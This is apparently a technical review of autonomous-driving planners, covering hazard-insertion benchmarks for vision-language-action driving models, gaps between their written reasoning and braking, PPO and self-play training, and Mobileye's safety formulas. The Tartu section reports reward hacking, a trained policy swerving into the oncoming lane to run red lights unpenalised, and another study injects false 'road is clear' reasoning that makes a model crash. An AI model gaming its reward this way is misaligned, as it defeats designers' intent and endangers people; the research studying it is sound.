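Recordings of ordinary driving rarely show what a planner would do if someone suddenly appeared in front of the car. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) therefore edited recorded scenes, 3,228 from NAVSIM and 1,045 from NVIDIA's public driving data, in which the cars were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. For each scene, a program worked out where the car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later, and placed a pedestrian crossing the road, a pedestrian standing still or a stationary car there. The edit changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, and kept them consistent across the edited camera views and earlier frames.

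Each model then planned for the original scene and for the edited one, and Theodoridis and colleagues checked both plans against the inserted object. The plan for the original scene shows what would happen if the model ignored the object, and the difference between the two plans shows the effect of seeing it. A plan counts as safe if it causes no collision in the first four seconds and, in the NAVSIM scenes, stays within the drivable area.

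Most of these situations do not require extreme braking. A car travelling at a steady speed v that would reach an object in τ seconds can stop just in time by braking at v / 2τ. At 40 km/h with two seconds left, the required braking is 2.8 metres per second squared, well within the range of everyday driving. It rises to 5.6 with one second left and to 11 with half a second left, which is more than a car can normally manage. Collisions that even full braking could not prevent occurred only at half a second, and excluding them barely changed the results.

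The test included six models. Four are vision-language-action models: AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and two Alpamayo models. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are world-action models, which start from a network trained to generate video instead of one trained on language. The table gives the share of safe plans when the object was two seconds away, the easiest setting.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
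|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA scenes | 37.8% | 38.0% | 27.4% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA scenes | 36.2% | 18.1% | 27.2% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM scenes | 14.6% | 22.7% | 32.5% |
| Alpamayo 2 Super, NAVSIM scenes | 18.9% | 23.5% | 32.6% |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM scenes | 1.2% | 1.3% | 3.8% |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM scenes | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM scenes | 0.3% | 2.2% | 5.8% |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM scenes | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.4% |

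Even in the best result, Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, 62 per cent of plans were unsafe. Only 2.3 per cent of the plans made without the pedestrian would have been safe, so seeing the pedestrian did make a difference. When Alpamayo 1.5 failed to avoid a collision in NVIDIA's scenes, it often reduced the speed of impact, by up to 10 km/h on average. The four models other than Alpamayo reduced it by less than 2 km/h. In about a third of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian, AutoVLA's plan moved by less than 5 centimetres on average.

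The inserted objects are not fully realistic, which could have misled the models, but a standard object detector found 99.3 per cent of them. Theodoridis and colleagues also took 308 real scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle ahead and changed only the speed information, so that the car seemed to be approaching too fast. ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which use a single current image, produced no safe plans at half a second or one second, and only 23 to 29 per cent of their plans were safe at two seconds. Unrealistic pixels are therefore an unlikely explanation for these three models' failures.

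Other limits are more serious. The Alpamayo models expect images a tenth of a second apart, but NAVSIM's are half a second apart, and the models received images from only three cameras there, so their results on NVIDIA's own scenes are the better guide. The test covers one kind of danger at low speed, and all six models are research models, so we can't infer a collision rate for any car on the road. The test is also open-loop, so the models can't adjust their plans as the scene unfolds, whereas a car replans several times a second and might brake harder as it gets closer to the pedestrian.

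### When the car can replan

In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), one of whom works at NVIDIA, tested this possibility with Alpamayo 1.5. In AlpaSim, they placed a stationary vehicle 40 metres ahead in the car's lane and let the model keep replanning. Across 24 scenes, the share of runs with a front collision rose from about one in four without the vehicle to about four in five with it. When the model replanned with the vehicle still 8 to 24 metres away, braking at 0.35 to 1.4 metres per second squared would have been enough to stop.

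Inserting a vehicle where none had been might still have confused the model. In a stricter test, Cercola and colleagues stopped a vehicle that was already driving ahead in the recording. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid it, the model slowed by about 2 metres per second compared with its normal drive. It still hit the stopped vehicle in 13 scenes, so replanning did not solve the problem, at least in this simulator.

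The model's internal data included information about the hazard. Cercola and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the model's image-processing part, using pairs of simulated scenes that were identical apart from an obstacle. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the classifier identified which was which 99.8 per cent of the time. Yet in every scene with an obstacle 8 to 12 metres away, at least some of the model's plans would have hit it. At 8 metres, most plans had the car brake almost to a stop, but too late.

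The planned speed depended mainly on the car's recent speed. Cercola and colleagues removed one input at a time and measured how far the plan moved forwards or backwards. Removing the record of the car's own motion had roughly ten times the effect of blanking the cameras, even in clips that NVIDIA had marked as unusual. The copycat problem therefore also appears in a model that writes out its reasons. The cameras mattered much more for steering.

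The action expert can also produce the braking that was missing. Cercola and colleagues left the network unchanged and added a correction to each step of flow matching, which pushed the unfinished plan away from the obstacle. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that ran into it fell from 58.1 to 14.5 per cent in simulated scenes. In the 24 scenes with the stopped vehicle, collisions fell from 13 to none. They could also estimate the position from the model's own image data. At simulated sites that their estimator had not seen before, this reduced the share of bad plans from 65.0 to 11.7 per cent, without shortening the plans for empty roads. The method may work less well in surroundings that look very different from the simulated ones.

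### Whether the written reasons steer the car

In most edited scenes with a pedestrian, the written reasoning of both Alpamayo models mentioned the pedestrian and included an instruction to slow down or stop, but the plan then slowed too little. Alpamayo 2 Super, which has more parameters and was trained on more driving data, recognised that a standing pedestrian was in the lane about as often as Alpamayo 1.5 did (56 and 60 per cent of cases). But by the end of the four seconds, its plans had slowed by only 7.7 km/h on average, compared with 13.0 km/h for Alpamayo 1.5.

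Theodoridis and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with a fixed instruction to stop immediately. This raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's plans that avoided a collision by 7 to 15 percentage points, depending on the object, but more than half still collided. For Alpamayo 2 Super, no replacement text changed the share by more than 2.6 points. Cercola and colleagues found a similar gap between reasoning and planned motion when they turned a simulated stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10 to 99 per cent, but the planned distance changed by only 41 centimetres.

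One study seems to contradict these results. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested Alpamayo 1.5 in the CARLA simulator and found that its reasoning strongly influences its driving. When the road was empty, they inserted sentences about a pedestrian or a car into its reasoning. After about six seconds, the model had driven 15 metres less if the text mentioned a pedestrian and 20 metres less if it mentioned a car. They also told the model that the road was clear when it was not. With a pedestrian near the kerb, it hit the pedestrian in all four trials, although it had always stopped when it used its own reasoning. With a pedestrian in the middle of the lane, it crashed in three of four trials. When a stopped car filled the lane, the false text had no effect.

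The findings are compatible because the false pedestrian had only a small effect on a single plan. It shortened the distance covered in two seconds by 35 centimetres, which corresponds to braking at less than 0.2 metres per second squared. Braking this gently can bring a car almost to a halt on an empty road if every new plan repeats it, but it is far too weak when someone is two seconds away. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that Alpamayo learned from real images, so the artificial ones in CARLA probably made it rely more on the text than it normally would.

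Manalu and colleagues changed the meaning of the reasoning in four driving models and compared the effect with that of a harmless rewording. The plans changed much less than when the cameras went blank. While trying to make Alpamayo faster, Jeon and colleagues had it use the same reasoning text for several plans instead of writing separate text for each, as it does by default. The plans remained almost as varied, which indirectly suggests that differences in the text had little influence. Sharing the text and using memory more efficiently cut computing time by up to 69 per cent.

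Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, looked for parts of Alpamayo 1.5 that they could remove. In the later layers of its language model, the parts that mattered most for writing the reasoning often differed from those that mattered most for the plan. Navigation instructions are also only loosely linked to motion. Martinez-Sanchez and Greer (2026), in *Instructions Before Actions*, fine-tuned four driving models on recorded drives with spoken directions. The models then predicted the driver's path much better, but removing a passenger's instructions still had inconsistent effects. At real junctions, however, Alpamayo 2 Super became clearly better at following directions that differed from what the driver had done.

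A model's explanation can match its action even when the meaning of the explanation did not influence the action. Nguyen and colleagues found that the text and actions of ORION, another driving model, agreed more often than Alpamayo's. But shuffling the words of a text that had made ORION brake left the braking effect unchanged, and filling the text with the word "depicts" nearly doubled it. The text and the plan agreed because both were based on the same images.

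A tighter link between the car's written reasoning and its driving isn't always safer, because a mistake in the reasoning then becomes a mistake in driving, as in the crashes after the false "road is clear" text. But if the driving doesn't follow the reasoning, engineers can't use the reasoning to explain or predict what the car will do.

### Teaching a model to brake

Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that these models often recognise hazards but lack the behaviour to act on them. The evidence for this is strong for pedestrians, but recognition is part of the problem with stationary cars. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary in only 33 per cent of cases, and Alpamayo 2 Super did so in 24 per cent.

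"Lacking the behaviour" also needs qualifying, because Alpamayo's action space includes full braking, and the experiments with corrected flow matching show that its action expert can produce a stop. Drivers also brake at 2.8 metres per second squared quite often, for example at traffic lights. But they rarely get within two seconds of a stationary obstacle while still at speed, because they normally slow down much earlier. The recordings therefore contain plenty of braking but very few examples of it in this situation.

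Training for a higher benchmark score can reduce how much a planner benefits from seeing an obstacle. ReCogDrive's NAVSIM score rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8 over its three stages of training. At speeds below 20 km/h, seeing a stationary car two seconds ahead raised the share of safe plans by 10.4 percentage points after the first stage, 4.9 after the second and 3.3 after the third. Part of the first drop may come from a change in how the model produced its actions. NAVSIM contains very few emergencies, so its score did not reflect the decline.

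Adding dangerous scenes to ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning would probably not have fixed this. The method generates a group of plans for each scene and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If every plan hits the pedestrian and receives the same reward, the model learns nothing from that scene. Theodoridis and colleagues generated groups of 32 plans for 300 dangerous scenes. Only 1.3 per cent of the groups contained a safe plan that training would have reinforced, and none for stationary cars did. Trial and error in such a large action space does not help if the policy almost never tries the right action.

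They therefore trained ReCogDrive on examples of the right response. For each of 11,742 edited scenes with an object in the car's path, a program kept the human driver's path but calculated new speeds, so that the car braked evenly, at no more than 8 metres per second squared, and stopped a metre before the object. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with an object 11 metres ahead has 10 metres to stop, so it has to brake at 10² / (2 × 10) = 5 metres per second squared. An equal number of scenes had the same objects beside the car's path, with the driver's normal behaviour as the right answer, so that the model would not learn to brake for every inserted object. Ordinary scenes made up the remaining third.

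Training changed only the part of the network that generates actions and took just 276 updates. Averaged over all objects and distances, seeing the hazard now raised the share of safe plans by 41.4 percentage points, compared with 0.5 before training. The NAVSIM score fell only from 86.2 to 86.0. ReCogDrive also braked for animals, which had not appeared in the edited training scenes. Seeing an animal raised the share of safe plans by 28.1 points, compared with 0.1 before. In the 308 real scenes with a stationary vehicle, safe plans rose from 6.8 to 54.2 per cent. Since the vision-language part had not changed, it must already have supplied enough information to tell that the road was blocked.

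This result is encouraging for the long tail because, although the things that can block a road may be endless, the useful responses are few and engineers can train them directly. The improved model was still unsafe in nearly half of the real scenes, though, and nobody has yet shown that it brakes in time when it has to replan continuously. Learning to brake also had a small drawback, as the model's plans covered at least a fifth less distance than before in 0.9 per cent of the original scenes, which had no inserted object.

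## Trial and error in simulation: small sets of controls and self-play

ReCogDrive would have struggled to learn emergency braking by trial and error, because almost none of its attempts avoided the pedestrian. A policy that starts with no driving skill has this problem in every situation. Reinforcement learning can make an action more likely only after the policy has tried it, so the first useful manoeuvre has to happen by chance.

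Suppose a car must steer left for one second and back for another to get past a parked van, and it chooses a steering angle ten times a second. If a third of the available angles would work at each step, random steering succeeds about once in 3^20, or 3.5 billion, attempts. This estimate is too pessimistic, since a car can correct some wrong choices, but usually the left and right commands cancel out and the car hits the van. A car that chose an angle only every 0.3 seconds would need about seven right choices and would succeed about once in 3^7, or 2,187, attempts.

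A finer grid of steering angles doesn't change these odds if the same share of angles works, but it gives the policy more actions to learn about and fewer attempts at each. A wider grid makes the odds worse because it adds sharp angles that are almost never right. Designers can also give small rewards along the way, such as for staying near the middle of the lane. This speeds up learning, but a policy may learn to collect these rewards without driving well. Delavari and colleagues reviewed about 100 studies that used the CARLA simulator and still list rewards that come too rarely as an open problem.

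### How PPO works

The systems in this section all rely on *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), a method from 2017. It trains a policy, which chooses actions, together with a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. Training repeats four steps:

1. The policy drives in the simulator, picking actions at random according to its current probabilities.
2. For each action, a program calculates the *advantage*, which is how much better the result was than the critic had estimated. In the simplest version, A = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Here r is the immediate reward, V(s) and V(s′) are the critic's estimates before and after the action, and γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.
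3. Training raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.
4. Training also moves the critic's estimates closer to the rewards that actually followed.

If the critic's estimate is 0.50 before an action and 0.60 after it, and the action brings a reward of 0.10, then with a discount factor of γ = 0.99 the advantage is 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.194. Because the advantage is positive, training makes the action more likely.

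A few lucky results could change the policy so much that it drives badly, and it would then collect bad data for the next round. PPO therefore divides each action's new probability by its old one to get a ratio ρ, and maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" limits ρ to the given range. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 10 per cent and a positive advantage earns no further credit once its probability reaches 12 per cent. For a negative advantage, the credit stops at 8 per cent.

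### Twenty-two actions and no brake

Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon measured how much a smaller action space helps in *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*. They used PPO to train a simulated car in CARLA with nine different action sets. In the two full sets, steering values were 0.1 apart on a scale from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right). One set covered −0.5 to 0.5, with 11 steering values, and the other covered the whole scale, with 21. The car could combine each steering value with a throttle of 0 or 0.2, so the two sets had 22 and 42 actions. None of the nine sets included a brake, so the car could slow down only by coasting.

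The researchers reduced the full sets in three ways:

- A *fixed* set keeps a few steering values for the whole of training, such as −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2.
- *Action masking* keeps the full set but temporarily gives some actions a probability of zero. Here the car could choose only steering values within 0.2 of its current one.
- A *relative* set contains changes to the current steering, from −0.2 to 0.2, instead of steering values.

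The table shows the five sets that the researchers tested after training. They left out the 42-action set because its reward in training was too low. The target is 60 per cent of the highest average reward that any set achieved.

| Action set | Choices at each step | Training steps to reach the target | Successful test runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, −0.5 to 0.5 | 22 | 1.88 million | 35 of 55 |
| Fixed, five steering values | 10 | 1.41 million | 35 of 55 |
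| Masked, −0.5 to 0.5 | 6 to 10 | 2.75 million | 35 of 55 |
| Relative, −0.5 to 0.5 | up to 10 | 1.02 million | 43 of 55 |
| Relative, −1 to 1 | up to 10 | 1.66 million | 20 of 55 |

The masked set and the narrower relative set allow almost the same steering at every moment, yet the relative set reached the target 2.7 times as fast. A likely reason is that its network has to learn "steer slightly further left" only once, whereas the masked set has a separate action for each steering value. Masking was also slower than using the full set, so removing bad options doesn't guarantee faster learning. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the results include only one training curve for each set.

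Repeating the test runs also added little evidence. The cars drove 11 routes five times each and always took their most probable action, so runs on the same route mostly ended the same way. With the masked set, the car completed every run on straight roads but only a quarter of the runs with a single turn. With the full set, it completed half of the straight runs and three quarters of the single-turn runs.

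On the straight routes, the car using the wider relative set earned the highest reward, although it reached the goal in only 40 per cent of runs. The car received points at every step for staying centred, pointing the right way and keeping moving. Reaching the goal added 200 points, about as much as two or three ordinary steps, so a car that wandered about could score more than one that reached the goal.

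The whole experiment took place in one CARLA town, with a reward that favoured speeds of up to 25 km/h, and the researchers leave varying the traffic density to future work. The car had no brake, so it couldn't learn to stop for anyone, and the experiment is therefore informative about following a road but not about avoiding accidents.

### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

To learn how to deal with traffic, a simulated car needs other road users that react to it. In *self-play*, copies of one policy control all the vehicles in a scene, and a single network learns from all of them, as *Scaling Curriculum Learning For Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains. The main attraction, described in *TerraZero* (2026), is that the traffic improves along with the policy, so the interactions become harder without anyone designing them.

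Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a driving policy through self-play on a far larger scale than anyone before them. Their simulator at Apple, Gigaflow, ran 38,400 worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres in under ten days on eight graphics processors, at a cost of up to about $8,000.

Gigaflow's policy has only 12 actions, each combining a lengthwise jerk of −15, −4, 0 or 4 metres per second cubed with a sideways jerk of −4, 0 or 4. During training it chooses an action every 0.3 seconds, so ten seconds allow about 4 × 10^35 sequences, compared with 10^196 in GPUDrive. The small set still allows hard braking. From a steady speed, choosing −15 once produces braking of about 4.5 metres per second squared within 0.3 seconds, much sooner than any plan in TreeIRL's tree could brake that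 hard. However, Gigaflow limits braking to 5 metres per second squared, which is less than a real car can manage on a dry road.

A car earns 1 point for each goal it reaches. It loses up to 3 points for leaving the road and up to 1 for crossing a stop line at a red light. For a collision it loses between 0 and 3 points, plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. Smaller terms cover comfort and lane keeping. The simulator draws these weights at random for each car, and the policy receives that car's weights as an input but not those of the other cars. A car with a collision weight of 0 loses 1 point by crashing at 10 metres per second, as much as it gains by reaching a goal. The other cars must learn to drive among such cars. Up to 5 per cent of cars also fail to see other vehicles at times, and up to 10 per cent brake sharply for no reason.

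Even a simple reward can have unwanted effects. With Gigaflow's γ of 0.999 per step, waiting for one minute lowers the value of everything that follows by 18 per cent. A car with 6 points still to collect would lose about 1.1 points by waiting, more than the largest penalty for running the light. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore limited red lights to ten seconds during training. The trained policy still waited at longer red lights in tests.

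Gigaflow also addresses the shortage of informative samples that Liu and Feng describe. After each round of driving, it discards every step whose advantage is close to zero. This filter removes about 80 per cent of steps on average and made training 2.3 times as fast. In a smaller experiment, a policy trained without it levelled off at a clearly lower score and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its goals in time.

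Some skills appeared only after long training. The researchers tested the policy on a motorway where an obstruction forced several lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion steps, or about 90 million kilometres, all of them got through reliably.

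### One incident in 17.5 years

The finished policy outscored the best earlier planners on three benchmarks without training on any of their recordings. On nuPlan's closed-loop test, in which other cars react, it scored 93.8, against 92.2 for the best earlier method. In Waymax, a simulator based on Waymo's recordings, it collided in 0.43 per cent of scenes. On CARLA it beat hand-written planners that also received exact positions. The CARLA result is less surprising, because Gigaflow's training maps were stretched and mirrored versions of CARLA's own.

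In the best-known result, the policy drove for an average of 17.5 years, or 3 million kilometres, between incidents, meaning collisions or leaving the road. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per crash reported to the police. For this test, however, copies of the same policy drove all the cars, and every copy had the most cautious settings. The researchers also removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the policy choose an action 15 times a second, and gave each copy dimensions for its own car that were 10 centimetres too large on every side.

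The policy's collision rate depends heavily on the other drivers. In Waymax, the policy drove among vehicles controlled by the intelligent driver model and had 187 collisions in 44,097 eight-second scenes, or one every 31 minutes. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all of them and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Most of the others resulted from swerving simulated vehicles or scenes that began with a collision. Counting only the five gives one collision in about 20 hours. The figure of 17.5 years is good evidence that the policy can coexist with careful copies of itself, but it isn't an estimate for a road with other drivers.

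### What happened in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu in Estonia tried to follow Gigaflow's approach, aiming eventually to drive a real car in their city. They used PufferDrive, an openly available self-play simulator, and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes. They trained two networks, one similar to Gigaflow's and the other a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The researchers needed finer steering angles, which is consistent with the poor results Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon got from wider sets of controls.

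CARLA's driving score, on which 100 is perfect, was far lower than Gigaflow's on all three sets of routes:

| Routes | Hand-written planner | Gigaflow | Tartu, Gigaflow-like network | Tartu, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA testing routes | 90 | 93 | 30 | 29 |
| LAV | 92 | 99 | 27 | 17 |
| Longest6 | 83 | 92 | 18 | 23 |

The Tartu networks are a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. One was trained on the equivalent of 630 years of driving and the other on 57, compared with 9,500 for Gigaflow. Their training also included none of CARLA's roads. The transformer hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, so collisions explain little of the gap between their scores. Much of its lost score came from mistakes at traffic lights and stop signs and from wrong turns.

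Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations. About 84 per cent arose because CARLA and the training simulator define a violation differently. In the remaining 16 per cent, the policy exploited a loophole in the training simulator, which represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and deducts points if a car touches a red line. The policy moved into the oncoming lane, drove past the end of the line and continued through the red light without a penalty.

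This is an example of *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. A penalty for being in the junction during a red light would close this loophole, but designers usually find such loopholes only after a policy has used them. Gigaflow ran very few red lights with what seems to be nearly the same rule, and Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

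Other faults came from missing rewards. The policy received no reward for stopping at a stop sign, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from the more common yield signs. It usually stopped only when another vehicle was coming. Of 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened when there was nobody to give way to, but 14 per cent were dangerous. The policy also had no specific reward for letting pedestrians cross. It stopped for a pedestrian waiting at a crossing in 39 per cent of tests. In tests where the pedestrian was already walking, it drove across in front of them 15 per cent of the time.

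### Conventions that only copies share

Sisask and colleagues also sent two cars towards a junction where one faced a stop line. The cars did not collide in any of the 63 tests, but in 59 per cent of them the car on the main road gave way to the car from the side road. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one test. The cars had learned their own rule for who goes first, which worked because both followed it, but a human driver on the main road would not expect to give way.

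In a Waymo test of how closely simulated traffic resembles real traffic, Gigaflow came close to methods trained on recorded driving. But a policy that resembles human driving on average can still yield to the wrong car.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, call such habits "effective but alien" conventions. They keep self-play and a simple reward for reaching the goal safely, but add a training term that favours agreement with recorded human driving. Thirty minutes of recordings was enough, about 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods use. Training took 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card, and the trained policies coordinated well with human trajectories not used in training.

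Half an hour of driving is far too little to learn how to drive. Plausibly, self-play teaches the skill, and the recordings only have to determine which of several equally workable conventions the policy adopts. *TerraZero* criticises an earlier method of this kind for tying the policy to recorded behaviour and limiting what self-play can discover. So little human data may constrain the policy less, but recordings this short will also contain few or none of the rare encounters in which people rely on conventions most.

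### DriveZero and the value of self-play

DriveZero, a system from the carmaker Xiaomi, raises the question of whether self-play is necessary. Its planner, DriveRL, learned with PPO in scenes taken from nuPlan's recordings. By default, the policy controls only one car, and the other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or follow the intelligent driver model.

DriveRL's actions are continuous, so it has infinitely many to choose from at every step. It can choose any jerk from −8 to 5 metres per second cubed and turn the front wheels at any rate up to 46 degrees per second. For each control, the network outputs a curve with a single peak that shows how likely it is to choose each value. A good result with one value also makes neighbouring values more likely, so the policy doesn't have to try them all. The number of actions is a poor guide to how much practice a policy needs. DriveRL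 trained on about 330 years of driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500, and still scored 94.3 on the nuPlan test, where Gigaflow scored 93.8.

However, DriveRL had other help. Its training goals were places that the recorded driver reached a little later, so the recordings determined where it should go but not how it should get there. It also received a reward at every step, calculated by multiplying six scores between 0 and 1 for qualities such as comfort, lane keeping and distance from danger. Multiplying the scores makes it harder to compensate for a low score with high ones. For example, five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 have an average of 0.77 but a product of only 0.06. This doesn't help with qualities that aren't scored, and the published reward has no term for red lights. Neither does nuPlan's score.

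Adding self-play to DriveRL brought no consistent gain on nuPlan. The researchers attribute this to the benchmark, which does not reward natural interaction because its other cars follow the intelligent driver model. The explanation is reasonable, but it also weakens DriveRL's own results, because half of its training scenes used replayed traffic and half used the intelligent driver model, the same two kinds of traffic as in the test, whereas Gigaflow trained with neither.

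Xiaomi did use self-play for the version it put in a small fleet of real cars. It showed one driving on a crowded city street but published no figures for distance driven or human takeovers. The case for self-play therefore rests on the expectation that real drivers react more like a learned policy than like a formula, and no published comparison on the road has tested this.

### From exact positions to camera images

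All of these policies receive the exact positions of other road users, which no real car has. Learning by trial and error directly from camera images would take too long, because every step requires running and training a much larger network. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, therefore divide the work between a teacher and a student. The teacher is a small policy that learns by self-play from exact positions. The student then learns to drive from images:

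1. Copies of the student drive all the cars in a simple rendered world, in which vehicles and pedestrians are boxes and traffic lights are small spheres.
2. In each situation that arises, the teacher takes over in a parallel copy of the simulation and shows where it would have driven.
3. Training moves the student's plan closer to the teacher's, and the student drives again.

This overcomes the main weakness of copying recordings, because the student gets the right answer for situations its own mistakes produced. Afterwards, the researchers retrain only the part of the network that processes images, using matching pairs of simulated and real views.

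They tested the student in HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from recorded scenes. The student scored 38.5 on average, while the same network trained on human trajectories scored 35.7. The gain came mainly from scenes of medium difficulty. In the most extreme scenes, the student did worse, scoring 21.6 compared with 32.5 for the network trained on human trajectories.

DriveZero also has a camera-based student, which learns from the teacher's trajectories for recorded scenes and never drives in a simulator. It scored 94.8 on NAVSIM, the same as human drivers, and 95.3 when trained with additional simulated scenes. This second version made more progress than the human drivers but scored 99.2 on the collision term, where they scored 100. In a smaller experiment, training on the teacher's trajectories alone gave a score of 93.6, compared with 93.9 for human trajectories.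 The score rose to 94.4 when the researchers also had the teacher drive to other destinations from the same starting point, which a recording can't show.

### Rare situations in a simulator

Supporters of large-scale simulation argue that enough of it will eventually cover the long tail of rare events, and for encounters between ordinary road users their argument is strong. Engineers can make rare behaviour common in simulation. DriveRL, for example, made some vehicles ahead brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. Reckless simulated drivers also provide crashes to learn from. In the Tartu simulator, cars with a collision weight below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic but were involved in 49 per cent of collisions. Gigaflow's policy learned to merge and turn through such practice, without any scripted scenarios.

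The argument is much weaker for anything the simulator leaves out. Every moving road user in Gigaflow follows the same equations of motion. A pedestrian is modelled as a very small car, so it can't step sideways off a kerb. *TerraZero* criticises this uniformity, along with the artificial maps. A fallen mattress may matter less, because a planner that represents objects only as boxes can treat it as a stationary car and brake. But a list of positions and speeds doesn't include a police officer's hand signals or a child's glance towards a ball, and more simulated driving won't add them.

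Errors in the simulator also become more important as the policy improves. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues fixed rare software bugs that would otherwise have dominated their collision counts. Most of the remaining cases of leaving the road came from gaps in the map, some less than a millimetre wide, which they set the simulator to ignore. Differences between simulated and real cars are harder to find by examining failures in the simulator. Even in another simulator, CARLA, the Tartu policies made no meaningful progress until training varied each car's response to steering and acceleration by up to 10 per cent.

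More computing power won't provide a missing reward either. Sisask and colleagues can add a penalty for driving past a waiting pedestrian, but they have not yet found a general way to check automatically whether a car gave way at a stop line.

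## Mobileye's formal limits on what the planner may do

Engineers can make a safety rule part of the reward, or they can write it as a formula that a separate program enforces while the car drives, whatever the planner has learned. Mobileye, an Israeli company that sells driver-assistance technology to carmakers, proposed a set of such formulas in 2017. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) combines them with a planner that chooses among whole manoeuvres instead of steering angles and accelerations.

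### A list of 14,400 manoeuvres

A driving instructor tells a learner to follow the car in front or to overtake it, without mentioning metres per second squared. In a *semantic action space*, the planner's actions are instructions of this kind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build each action from four parts:

- a sideways goal, which is one of four positions in one of up to four lanes (16 options)
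- a lengthwise goal, which is a place ahead of or behind one of eight nearby cars at one of three distances (48 options), a target speed (10), or a speed limit at a certain point, such as zero at a stop line (2)
- how hard the car may accelerate or brake to reach these goals (3 options)
- how the sideways and lengthwise movements overlap in time (5 options)

The planner overtakes a car by picking a place ahead of it and yields by picking a place behind it. The parts combine into 16 × 60 × 3 × 5 = 14,400 actions, or roughly 10^4. A formula turns each one into a trajectory that may last ten seconds. The planner scores every trajectory by its average reward and starts to follow the best. It repeats the process every tenth of a second, so it can abandon a manoeuvre if another driver reacts unexpectedly.

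A grid of ten sideways and ten lengthwise accelerations would allow 100^100, or 10^200, sequences over the same ten seconds. The semantic list has 14,400 entries however long a manoeuvre takes, because one entry covers the whole manoeuvre. But the planner looks only one manoeuvre ahead. If the car is behind a slow truck shortly before its exit, the planner won't overtake, even when there is time to get back into the exit lane, because the score doesn't include what happens after overtaking. Checking every pair of manoeuvres would mean scoring 207 million of them, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest learning an estimate of what comes next.

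They also expect this estimate to need much less data than a policy that chooses accelerations. Suppose the car has to take an exit in 200 metres. A policy that acts ten times a second must choose between starting the lane change now and starting it a tenth of a second later, but the delay hardly matters. If missing the exit lowers the score by 100 points and the delay lowers it by 0.1, an estimate that is off by 1 point is too inaccurate for this choice. The same estimate is easily accurate enough to choose between moving to the exit lane and staying out of it.

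*On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) had already described particular cases in which end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training a system in meaningful parts. Gigaflow has since learned to drive in traffic using actions that last only 0.3 seconds. It needed 1.6 billion kilometres of practice, which suggests that short actions increase the amount of practice needed but don't make learning impossible.

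Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua returned to the subject in May 2026 with *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026). They calculate that a very simple network, learning from one example at a time, needs at least about 1/(d × p²) training steps to learn a rare situation, where p is the share of examples that show it and d is the number of input dimensions. A situation that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. Common situations often have several good answers, but each recording shows only one. The network keeps adjusting to these arbitrary differences, and the adjustments outweigh what it learns from the few rare examples. A semantic action space doesn't remove this ambiguity, since overtaking and following can both be right.

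### A safe following distance

Mobileye's safety rules, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. A car must not hit the one ahead, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way. It must be careful where its view is limited and avoid an accident that someone else is causing if it can do so without causing another.

For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum gap is

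d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + a ρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time it may accelerate by at most a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b_min. The front car brakes by at most b_max.

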